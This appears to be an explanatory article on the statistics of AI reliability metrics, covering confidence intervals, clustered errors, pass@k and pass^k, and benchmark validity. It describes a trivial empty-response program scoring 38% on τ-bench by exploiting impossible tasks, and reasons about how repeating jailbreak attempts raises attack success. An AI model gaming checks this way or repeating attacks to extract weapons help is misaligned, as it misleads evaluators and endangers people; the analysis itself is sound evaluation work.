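# Statistical uncertainty and validity of the metrics used to report AI reliability

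## What reliability figures claim and how they can be wrong

AI reliability metrics measure how dependably an AI system does what it should. Developers publish them when they release a model, outside evaluators include them in test reports, and companies and public bodies consult them before buying. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names procurement as one of the decisions that such testing should inform. Most of the numbers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a rule for marking the answers. A typical result would be a 90% success rate on 100 customer-service tasks for an AI agent, which is a language model that uses software tools and acts over many steps.

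A company that wants the agent to handle its refund requests would like to conclude that nine requests in ten will go well. How far the figure supports that conclusion depends on what the evaluator did and what the figure estimates. A task is one test item, in this case one customer's request, and a run is the system's attempt at it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, uses "test item" and "trial" for the same things. Suppose the agent made one run at each of the 100 tasks and 90 runs succeeded.

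Statisticians call the quantity that a figure should estimate its estimand. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes two estimands that a single success rate may be meant to estimate. Benchmark accuracy is the expected success rate on these 100 tasks only. Generalized accuracy is the expected success rate on a wider population of similar tasks, of which the evaluator treats the 100 as a sample. The buyer instead wants to know the success rate on its own customers' requests, and generalized accuracy is informative about that only if those requests resemble the wider population.

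The 90% figure could also describe two very different agents: one that always succeeds on the same 90 tasks and always fails on the other ten, or one that has a 90% chance of succeeding on each task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. The difference matters because a company could send its staff the kinds of request that the first agent always fails, but it cannot predict which requests the second agent will fail. The company would have to run the same tasks repeatedly to find out which agent it has bought.

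Even if the sample is fair, another 100 tasks from the same population would probably have given a slightly different score. The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from its long-run average because of sampling. For a success rate of 0.9 on 100 independent tasks, it is sqrt(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or three percentage points. The product 0.9 × 0.1 is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result, and dividing it by the number of tasks gives the variance of the success rate.

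A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 84% to 96%. For a company with 1,000 refund requests a day, that range corresponds to about 40 to 160 failures a day.

If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true rate, provided that every assumption behind the calculation held. The 95% describes that procedure and is not the chance that the true rate lies between 84% and 96%, because any one interval either contains the true rate or misses it. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, lists this confusion among the fallacies. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found misreadings of confidence intervals even among people with long experience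 and substantial education.

An interval also applies to only one estimand. According to NIST, the simple calculation above gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. For example, the agent that always fails on the same ten tasks will score exactly 90 on that test every time, so there is no uncertainty about its benchmark accuracy, but its success rate on new tasks is still uncertain by several points.

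### Random and systematic error

The proviso about assumptions matters most. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces random error but not systematic error. Testing 400 tasks instead of 100 would halve the standard error to 1.5 points, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 0.3.

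Suppose a flawed checking script wrongly passes four attempts in every hundred, so that an agent whose long-run score is 90% really succeeds 86% of the time. With 100 tasks, the confidence interval is wide enough to contain 86% in about 68 of every 100 repetitions of the test. With 1,000 tasks it contains 86% in only about 2 of every 100, and with 10,000 practically never. The extra tasks narrow the interval around the wrong number, yet a buyer comparing the three reports would probably trust the last one most.

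*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports this pattern in simulations where error came from the choice of grading model and the wording of prompts. The more items a test had, the less often the usual 95% intervals contained the true value. In Messing's applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for such choices. Whether an error counts as random therefore depends partly on what the evaluator repeats. Using several grading models lets an evaluator measure the error that comes from the choice of model and average some of it away, which is impossible when the same model marks every output.

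Four sources of error recur in AI reliability figures.

Sampling error comes from having too few tasks or runs, and it is random as long as the evaluator draws the tasks fairly. A biased draw adds systematic error. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of a mathematics benchmark that reuses questions from an exam taken without calculators. The examiners will have picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the scores would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers. Adding more questions from the same exam would not fix this.

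Label noise means errors in the answer key or in the tests that decide whether an output is correct. These errors are systematic across reruns of the same benchmark because they are the same each time. A larger benchmark built to the same standard would have about the same share of errors.

Graders, whether programs, people or language models, can add both random and systematic error. A person's marking adds random error if it is erratic and systematic error if it is always lenient.

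The remaining source of error is weak construct validity, where a test measures something other than the property in the claim. This error is also systematic, and it is the hardest to find using the test itself. An auditor can check an answer key against a better one, but a better version of the same test won't reveal that its tasks measure the wrong property.

The JCGM notes that a systematic error can be corrected once it is known. For a buyer, an audited benchmark with a measured error rate is therefore more useful than a larger, unaudited one.

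### Two meanings of "reliability"

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses "reliability" as engineers do. A reliable AI system performs its intended function dependably, over a stated period and under stated conditions, and there is evidence that it does so. Psychologists and educational testers use the word for how consistent a measurement is when repeated. Both meanings appear in the literature on AI testing, sometimes in the same paper. Pan and colleagues, for example, also note that evaluations themselves have a reliability problem, because the ranking of agents changes with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge.

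Calling the consistency of test scores "repeatability" helps to distinguish it from the reliability of the system, since either can be present without the other. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task is unreliable, yet it will score close to 50% on every large test. A reliable agent's scores can vary between tests because the graders disagree.

Rabanser and colleagues divide the reliability of agents into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and define twelve metrics for them. Several of the measures in common use are theirs or close relatives:

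| Metric | What it reports |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | Probability of success in one run |
| pass@k | Probability of success in at least one of k runs |
| pass^k | Probability of success in all k runs |
| Consistency | How far repeated runs of a task end the same way, whether in success or in failure |
| Robustness ratio | Success rate under a disturbance, such as a reworded instruction or a tool fault, as a share of the undisturbed rate |
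| Calibration error | Average gap between the system's stated confidence and how often it succeeds at that confidence |
| Brier score | Average squared distance between stated confidence and the actual outcome |
| Violation rate | Share of runs in which the system breaks a stated rule, such as a ban on deleting data |
| Time horizon | Length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which the system succeeds with a set probability, often 50% |

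These metrics estimate different quantities, so the same runs can give different impressions depending on which metric is reported. With more runs per task, pass@k cannot fall and pass^k cannot rise. A developer could report pass@k and a sceptical customer pass^k without either making an arithmetic mistake. Consistency can also mislead, because a system that fails every time is perfectly consistent.

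All of the metrics also depend on a judgment about each run, so they inherit any errors in that judgment. For example, Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to decide whether an agent broke a rule, and their violation figures can be no better than its decisions. Pan and colleagues recommend tying every reported incident rate to a versioned description of how the evaluator measured it, instead of treating the rate as a property of the model alone. This seems right for the other metrics too, since each depends on many choices.

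### When a repeatable score is wrong

τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers, provides an example of a repeatable but invalid score. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible because the customer asks for a ticket change that the rules forbid, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a trivial program that returned empty responses. The benchmark counted these as successes on the impossible tasks, and the program scored 38% overall, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

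The program does nothing on every run, so its score has no run-to-run error. Its consistency is perfect and its pass^k is 38% for any k, yet it cannot look up a booking or read a ticket rule. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, which requires that a system can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task should test. They contrast task validity with outcome validity, which requires that a pass from the marking procedure means the task succeeded.

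Agreement between graders does not show that their scores are valid. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) considers a panel that marks conversations with a badly calibrated simulated customer. The panel may agree perfectly, but "agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion." Language models that act as judges can also give consistent but invalid verdicts. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits that altered the quality being judged and found that the verdicts mostly did not change.

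Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which sets out the psychological theory behind the idea, stresses that validity is a property of how people interpret and use scores. The 90% might therefore be good evidence that the agent can settle routine refunds for cooperative customers, but poor evidence that a company can let it handle refunds unsupervised. NIST gives a similar example from capability claims, in which accuracy at answering mathematics problems becomes a claim about "mathematical reasoning".

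*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* takes two main threats to validity from the psychologist Samuel Messick. A test may leave out part of the property it is meant to measure, as a refund benchmark would if none of its customers lied. Or its scores may depend on something else, such as the format of the answer. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant easiness when it makes items easier for candidates who lack the skill. The airline tasks that reward doing nothing are a pure example.

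Researchers can gather several kinds of evidence about validity. Content evidence shows whether the tasks cover everything the claim does, including the parts that are hard to score automatically. Criterion evidence compares the scores with an outside standard, such as experienced refund staff's reviews of the same agent's work. Predictive evidence is a type of criterion evidence that shows whether test scores forecast performance in deployment. It bears most directly on the buyer's question, but it requires records of real use that a benchmark's makers may not have.

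Convergent evidence shows whether scores rise and fall with other measures of the same property, and discriminant evidence shows whether they stay distinct from measures of different properties. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied both checks to 56 AI benchmarks, but its discriminant analyses do not account for a single general ability that may drive scores on many benchmarks. This complicates the check for reliability metrics in particular. If robustness scores rise with capability scores, the correlation alone is not enough to tell whether more capable models are more robust or the robustness test is mostly measuring capability again.

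## Theory: sampling error in a success rate

In February 2026 NIST warned that some common ways of analysing benchmark results give invalid estimates of uncertainty. Part of the problem is that evaluators often do not say whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is measured on a fixed set of tasks, so its uncertainty comes only from variation in the agent's behaviour between tests, while generalized accuracy is also uncertain because of the choice of tasks.

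Suppose an agent makes N independent runs at each of the M tasks in a test. If its probability of success on a given task is p, its success rate on that task has variance p(1 − p)/N. The overall score is the average of the M task success rates, so for a fixed set of tasks its variance is W/(MN), where W, the within-task variance, is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks.

If the tasks are random draws from a population, p also varies with the draw. Let B, the between-task variance, be the variance of p across the population. The average of M independently drawn values of p has variance B/M, and the law of total variance allows us to add the two parts:

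variance of the score = B/M + W/(MN) = (B + W/N)/M

This is the variance for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the tasks do not change, so B drops out and only W/(MN) remains.

The usual formula for one run per task therefore suits generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. It uses the score times one minus the score, which estimates B + W and so includes the between-task variance, B. The formula is right for both only if B is zero, meaning that every task is equally hard for the agent.

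The two refund agents from the earlier example are the extreme cases. If one always fails on a fixed tenth of all tasks, W is zero and B is 0.09. If the other has a 90% chance on every task, B is zero and W is 0.09. Their standard errors on a 100-task test, in percentage points, are:

| Estimand and number of runs per task | Agent that always fails the same tasks | Agent with a 90% chance on every task |
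|---|---|---|
| Generalized accuracy, 1 run | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Generalized accuracy, 10 runs | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | 0 | 3.0 |
| Benchmark accuracy, 10 runs | 0 | 0.9 |

Two or more runs per task are enough to estimate both B and W. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) shows that calculating the variance within each task and then averaging across tasks is much more precise than measuring the spread of overall scores across repeats of the whole test, which wastes most of the data. In Wang's example of 100 tasks with five runs each, the estimate from the overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the task-level estimate.

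### Repeated runs are not extra tasks

Counting every run as a separate task can make the standard error too small. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) give a simulated example in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. They drew success probabilities for 20 tasks at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 20 runs of each task. The agent succeeded in 48% of the 400 runs. The standard error for generalized accuracy was 0.073 when the runs were grouped by task, but 0.025 when they were treated as 400 separate tasks. The 95% confidence interval was 34% to 63% with grouping and would be 43% to 53% without it.

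Within-task variation alone gave a standard error of 0.020, which is the correct one for benchmark accuracy. The pooled standard error of 0.025 is therefore wrong for both estimands. It is roughly what 400 different tasks, run once each, would have given.

Running each task more times makes the mistake worse. With 100 runs on each of the 20 tasks, the pooled standard error would fall to about 0.011, while the correct one would stay near 0.07 because the sample still contains only 20 tasks.

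For a fixed total number of runs, W/(MN) is constant and B/M falls as the number of tasks rises, so spreading the runs over as many tasks as possible gives the most precise estimate of generalized accuracy. But writing and checking a new task may cost far more than another run, so some repetition is often sensible. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the gain from repetition when success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Compared with one run per task, two runs cut the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. No number of runs per task can cut it by more than two thirds.

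Some evaluators instead lower the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. This removes the run-to-run variation but triples the between-task variance from 1/12 to 1/4, which is as large as the total variance was before. Lowering the temperature can also shift the score. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%, and the evaluator has measured a different system from the one customers will use.

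When a model answers in a single token (a word or part of one), Miller recommends recording the probability it assigns to the correct token. This removes the run-to-run noise without changing the model. This method doesn't work for an agent that takes many steps, so the evaluator has to average over runs.

### Related tasks

The derivation also assumes that the tasks are independent draws. Many benchmarks break this assumption, for example by asking several questions about one passage. Ten refund requests that differ only in the customer's name give an evaluator little more information than one.

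Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. For every ordered pair of different tasks in the same group, the analyst multiplies the two tasks' deviations from the average score. The analyst then sums these products, divides by the square of the number of tasks, and adds the result to the usual variance. If related tasks tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

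The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats the same school mathematics questions in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it hardly changed.

Survey statisticians use a simpler formula for planning. With m tasks per group and a correlation ρ between the results of tasks in the same group, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the tasks were independent. This factor is called the design effect. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the formula on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each mathematics problem from a template. For the small mathematics model tested, ρ was about 0.74. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the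 design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so 100 problems give about the same precision as 13 independent ones.

Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded how much the score varied. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary 95% intervals had about the same width in both cases, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. A developer comparing two versions of a model on the ten-template test could easily see a ten-point difference that was only noise.

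Grouping matters less in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in 12 Python software projects. Tasks from the same project are only weakly related, with ρ around 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks chosen at random.

Clustered methods also need a large enough sample, but the number of groups matters more than the number of tasks. Qiu tried resampling whole groups, which is closely related to using clustered standard errors. The resulting 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with one project, because a single project provides no information about how projects differ.

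Qiu corrects the ordinary interval by estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and multiplying the interval's width by the square root of the design effect. The correction brought coverage on the concentrated tests to between 93% and 98%. It worked less well for pass@16, whose variance follows a different formula.

### Comparing two systems

If two agents attempted the same tasks, an evaluator can compare their dependability by subtracting their results task by task and calculating the standard error of the average difference. Tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the other, and the subtraction cancels out this shared difficulty.

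Suppose two refund agents each try the same 200 tasks, and one succeeds on 180 and the other on 170. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 3.3 points and a 95% interval from −1.5 to 11.5, so a buyer could not rule out that the agents are equally good. Now suppose the task-level records show 14 tasks on which only the better agent succeeded and four on which only the other did. Comparing the agents task by task gives a paired standard error of 2.1 points and an interval from 0.9 to 9.1, which excludes zero. This narrower interval requires no extra runs, but the evaluator has to keep the task-level results, which a published pair of averages leaves out.

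Wang measured the gain from pairing on more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per question, the paired standard error of a difference was usually about as large as the standard error of a single model's score. Without pairing it would be about 1.4 times as large. Averaging over repeated answers often helped more, because similar models tend to find the same questions hard and most of the remaining noise came from the randomness of their answers. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these typical values for models that solve about half:

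| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over repeated answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired and averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

All of Wang's data come from tests that mark answers correct or incorrect, so the pattern may not hold for other reliability metrics, such as violation rates. Wang also did not adjust for related questions.

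### How many tasks a comparison needs

An evaluator can use the same variances to plan a test. Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Miller's formula for a paired comparison, with the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, is:

number of tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V + W₁/N + W₂/N) / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, N is the number of runs per task, and W₁ and W₂ are the two systems' within-task variances. V is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two systems' success probabilities. The 1.96 comes from the false-positive rate and the 0.84 from the power.

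Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a difference of three points, so d is 0.03, and both systems' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Each has a between-task variance of 1/12, so V is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12. With no run-to-run noise, the test would need 7.85 × (1/12) / 0.0009, or about 727 tasks. Miller gets 969 for this case by using 1/9 for V, which seems to be an arithmetical slip.

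Run-to-run noise changes the required number of tasks far more than the slip does. With W at 1/6 for each system, the number rises to about 3,630 with one run per task, but only to about 1,020 with ten. Fewer tasks are needed when both systems succeed most of the time, because the variance is lower. By Wang's rule of thumb, the paired variance for two agents with success rates near 90% is about 0.09, so about 785 tasks with one run each are enough.

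Many agent benchmarks are much smaller than this. Under the worked example's assumptions, the smallest difference that a 198-task test would detect with 80% power is about 13 points with one run per task and 7 points with ten. Small tests can still show that one agent is far better than another, but a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that the leading agent is better.

### Intervals for small tests

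Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how many results are enough. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks, and repeated this five times. The normal-approximation intervals contained the true rate too rarely at every size. With 100 tasks, nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time.

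Coverage is below that average for highly reliable agents, because the approximation is worst for success rates near 100%, the range developers aim for. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time will pass all 100 tasks in about 13% of tests. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true rate. Coverage for this agent is only about 87%.

The Wilson interval fixes this by not calculating the standard error from the observed rate, as the normal approximation does. It considers every possible true rate, calculates the standard error that rate implies, and keeps the rate if the observed result is within 1.96 of those standard errors. A true rate of 90%, for example, implies a nonzero standard error even when the agent passed everything, so the interval still has some width.

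A Bayesian alternative first assumes that all success rates are equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. After S successes and F failures, the updated beliefs follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. The table compares the methods for an agent that passes 20 tasks out of 20, and its last column gives Bowyer and colleagues' findings on small tests.

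| Method | 95% interval for 20 out of 20 | Coverage in small tests |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | Too low |
| Bootstrap | 100% to 100% | Too low |
| Wilson | 84% to 100% | Close to 95% |
| Bayesian (beta) | 84% to 99.9% | Close to 95% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 83% to 100% | Above 95% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. Their simulations somewhat favored the Bayesian interval because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that it assumes, which guarantees that its average coverage is right. When the researchers drew the rates from other distributions, it still generally did no worse than the normal approximation. The Wilson interval did well without this advantage and is just as easy to calculate, so it seems the safer default for a single success rate.

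Researchers agree less about how to compare two systems on a small number of tasks. Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian method for paired results. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran newer simulations for tests with fewer than 100 tasks and preferred an interval by the statisticians Bonett and Price. This normal-approximation interval counts the tasks on which only the first system succeeded and those on which only the second did, then adds one imaginary task to each count. Arawjo found that it had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than the Bayesian method, and ran much faster.

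In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small tests with related tasks, the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends also gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group of related tasks had the right coverage. Here too, the simulated data came from the model that the Bayesian method assumed.

Miller and Bowyer et al. give different advice, but both accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of independent questions. Bowyer et al. deliberately give no exact size at which the approximation becomes safe, since that size depends on the success rate and on how the tasks are related.

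### The bootstrap

Many evaluation tools calculate intervals with the bootstrap. The program draws a new set of tasks from the original ones at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. The method needs no formula for the variance, so it can handle complicated metrics.

The bootstrap can only reuse the results that the evaluator already has, so it does not solve the problem of small samples. If an agent passed all 20 tasks, every resample also scores 100%. Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every small-test setting, and that on paired pass-or-fail results no version reached 95% coverage even with 100 tasks. One version, the smooth bootstrap, performed acceptably on graded scores, but its intervals became wider than necessary as tests got larger. Miller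 considers the bootstrap unnecessary for large tests and simple averages because the formula gives the same answer.

The bootstrap is more useful when the data have several levels, if the analyst resamples all of them. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) tests this in simulations of agents that operate computer software. Each scenario had several configurations of the software environment, and the agent made several runs in each. Resampling only the runs gave intervals that covered the true overall score 17% of the time. Resampling the configurations as well raised this to 56%, and adding the scenarios brought it to 95%. Resampling only the runs treats the scenarios as fixed, which is the same mistake as counting runs as tasks.

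In the same simulations, with three runs per configuration (a common number in this field), the normal approximation's interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while Wilson's interval contained it about 95% of the time. Agents mostly either always succeeded or always failed in a given configuration, so the three results were often identical, which gave the normal interval zero width.

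### Mixed models and item difficulty

All the intervals for a single system so far use only that system's results. A generalized linear mixed model analyses many systems together and estimates how hard each task is. In its simplest form it assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = capability of the system − difficulty of the task

where p is the system's probability of success on the task. The logarithm of the odds can take any value, so the model never predicts a probability below 0 or above 1. "Mixed" means that the model combines fixed quantities, here each system's capability, with random ones. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a population, usually with a bell-shaped distribution. To get generalized accuracy, the analyst averages a system's predicted success rate over that whole distribution.

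NIST applied such mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test of knowledge). *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, compares the intervals for GPQA-Diamond. All the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the simple average gave the widest intervals. Using repeated runs narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. The intervals for benchmark accuracy were narrower than those for generalized accuracy, so two models may differ significantly on these questions without good evidence that they would differ on new ones.

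The statistical models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On "Penguins in a Table", the language models were more consistent from run to run but varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore add more precision to the "Formal Fallacies" score, while a more precise "Penguins in a Table" score would need more questions.

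Estimates of difficulty can also help evaluators check the benchmark. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. An unusually hard question might also have a wrong answer in the key, so these questions are a good place for an auditor to start.

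The mixed model's narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. Like the simple average, the model assumes that the tasks are a fair, independent sample. It also assumes that task difficulties follow a particular distribution and that each task's difficulty relative to the others is the same for every system. The last assumption would fail if one system had seen some of the questions during training, because those questions would be easy for that system alone. Analysts can check some of these assumptions against the data, for example by comparing predicted and observed success rates. NIST claims the gain in precision only for models that fit the data well.

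Wang is more doubtful about the closely related item response models used in educational testing. Earlier studies found that they did not work well for language models, and Wang argues that when answers vary a lot between runs, a few results per question are not enough to attribute a failure to the question. Repeated runs would reduce this problem. NIST's models look most useful for a large benchmark with many systems and several runs per question. A company testing one agent on 30 tasks would gain little from them, because it has no results from other systems to estimate the tasks' difficulty from.

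### Unrepresentative tasks

Every interval for generalized accuracy assumes that the tasks are a random sample from the population of interest. Benchmark makers rarely draw tasks that way, and may instead choose ones that are easy to mark or that current models fail. Milletarì and Kundu note that deliberately chosen tasks may need a different statistical model, and that more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

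Suppose a refund agent succeeds on 95% of routine requests and 45% of disputed ones. A 100-task test with 90 routine requests and ten disputed ones would give a score of about 90%, with an interval from 84% to 96%. If 30% of a company's own requests are disputes, the agent will succeed on 80% of them, which is well below the interval.

If the test labels each request by type, the company can calculate a success rate for each type and weight the two rates by its own mix of requests. In this example that would give about 80%, but the standard error would rise from three points to five because the estimate would depend heavily on ten disputed requests. Qiu had a similar problem when sampling tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Giving each software project an equal chance of selection lowered scores by three to four points compared with the full benchmark, and weighting the tasks by difficulty removed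 most of the bias.

Weighting only works for differences that someone has recorded. If real customers are less patient or less honest than the simulated ones, and the test has no tasks that reflect that difference, there are no results to reweight. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, treats whether a score generalizes to the property of interest as logically prior to the statistical questions. To answer this, the company would have to compare the test's tasks with its own requests before calculating any interval.

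## Theory: repeated success and rare failures

A refund agent in daily use receives nearly the same request many times, and over thousands of requests even a small failure rate produces some failures. An average success rate is a poor measure of whether the agent will handle the same request correctly every time, so evaluators also report pass@k and pass^k.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent runs at a task succeeds. It suits tasks where a program can check every attempt and discard the bad ones, as unit tests do for code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave the standard way to estimate it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, for tasks that need consistency, such as customer service. If a refund agent pays the wrong customer in one run, a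 later success does not undo the harm.

Suppose an agent makes N runs at a task and c of them succeed. The evaluator can estimate both probabilities by looking at every possible group of k runs among the N:

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. With eight successes in ten runs, there are 120 groups of three, of which 56 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Only two runs failed, so every group of three contains at least one success, and the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. If the agent's true success rate on the task is p, each group of k runs contains only successes with probability p^k. The share of such groups therefore averages p^k over many repetitions of the test, so the estimator is unbiased. For a whole benchmark,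 the evaluator averages the estimates over the tasks.

The choice of metric can change the conclusion drawn from the same runs. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after extra training, with several runs at each task. The training raised its average success rate in all five business areas tested, by between 4 and 15 points. The confidence intervals for the improvement in pass@5 and pass@20 included zero, while pass^k rose more noticeably. The model probably became steadier on tasks it could already solve some of the time and learned to solve few new ones. That gain matters to a company that wants a dependable agent, but pass@20 alone would not have shown it.

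### Unit tests counted as runs

The pass@k formula is meant to use N, the number of separate runs, and c, the number of runs that succeed. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an implementation that instead sets N to the number of unit tests for one submitted program and c to the number it passes. A program that passes only one of five tests then gets a pass@5 of 100%, although it does not work. The score also depends on the number of tests. Of two programs that each passed 40% of their tests, the one with ten tests scored 97.6% and the one with five scored 100%.

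In Jiang and colleagues' simulated benchmark of ten tasks and three agents, pass@5 was between 96% and 98% when they counted tests, and between 0% and 12% when they counted runs. The size of that gap depends on their simulation, in which a run had to pass at least 95% of its tests to count as a success. They attribute the mistake of counting tests to "current implementations" but demonstrate it only in their own software, so it is unclear how common the mistake is.

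A small trial with real software bugs shows why tests cannot be counted in place of runs. An agent tried five tasks from SWE-bench Verified once each. Its programs passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests but fixed only one of the five bugs. On one task, it passed all 644 tests of existing features but failed both tests of the fix.

Jiang and colleagues call the corrected score reliability@k and say it measures whether a single deliberate attempt succeeds, which is what pass@1 measures. Their description is wrong for any k above 1, because their formula is still the one for at least one success in k runs.

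### Raising an average to a power

Cubing the average success rate can greatly underestimate pass^3 when success rates vary between tasks. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, so its average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Its pass^3 is 0.75 × 0.2³ + 0.25 × 0.8³ = 0.134, but the cube of the average is only 0.043. Calculating pass@3 from the average overestimates it, giving 73% when the true value is 61%.

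The cube of the average success rate, 4.3%, is the chance that three customers' requests, each drawn at random, all succeed. Pass^3 is instead the chance that a single request, drawn at random, succeeds in all three attempts. A buyer who reads a published pass^8 as the chance of serving the next eight customers well will usually be too optimistic.

The same arithmetic matters for security, where an attacker may need only one success. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, reports that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4% chance of success. If every attack had that chance on every try, an attacker who repeated one attack 50 times would succeed at least once about half the time. If 1.4% of attacks always worked and the rest never did, repeating a randomly chosen attack 50 times would still have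 only a 1.4% chance of success.

Runs of a single task can also depend on each other. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the estimators assume exchangeable runs, meaning their order makes no difference, and that this holds only if earlier runs leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If the first run issues a refund and nobody resets the database, the second run faces a different task.

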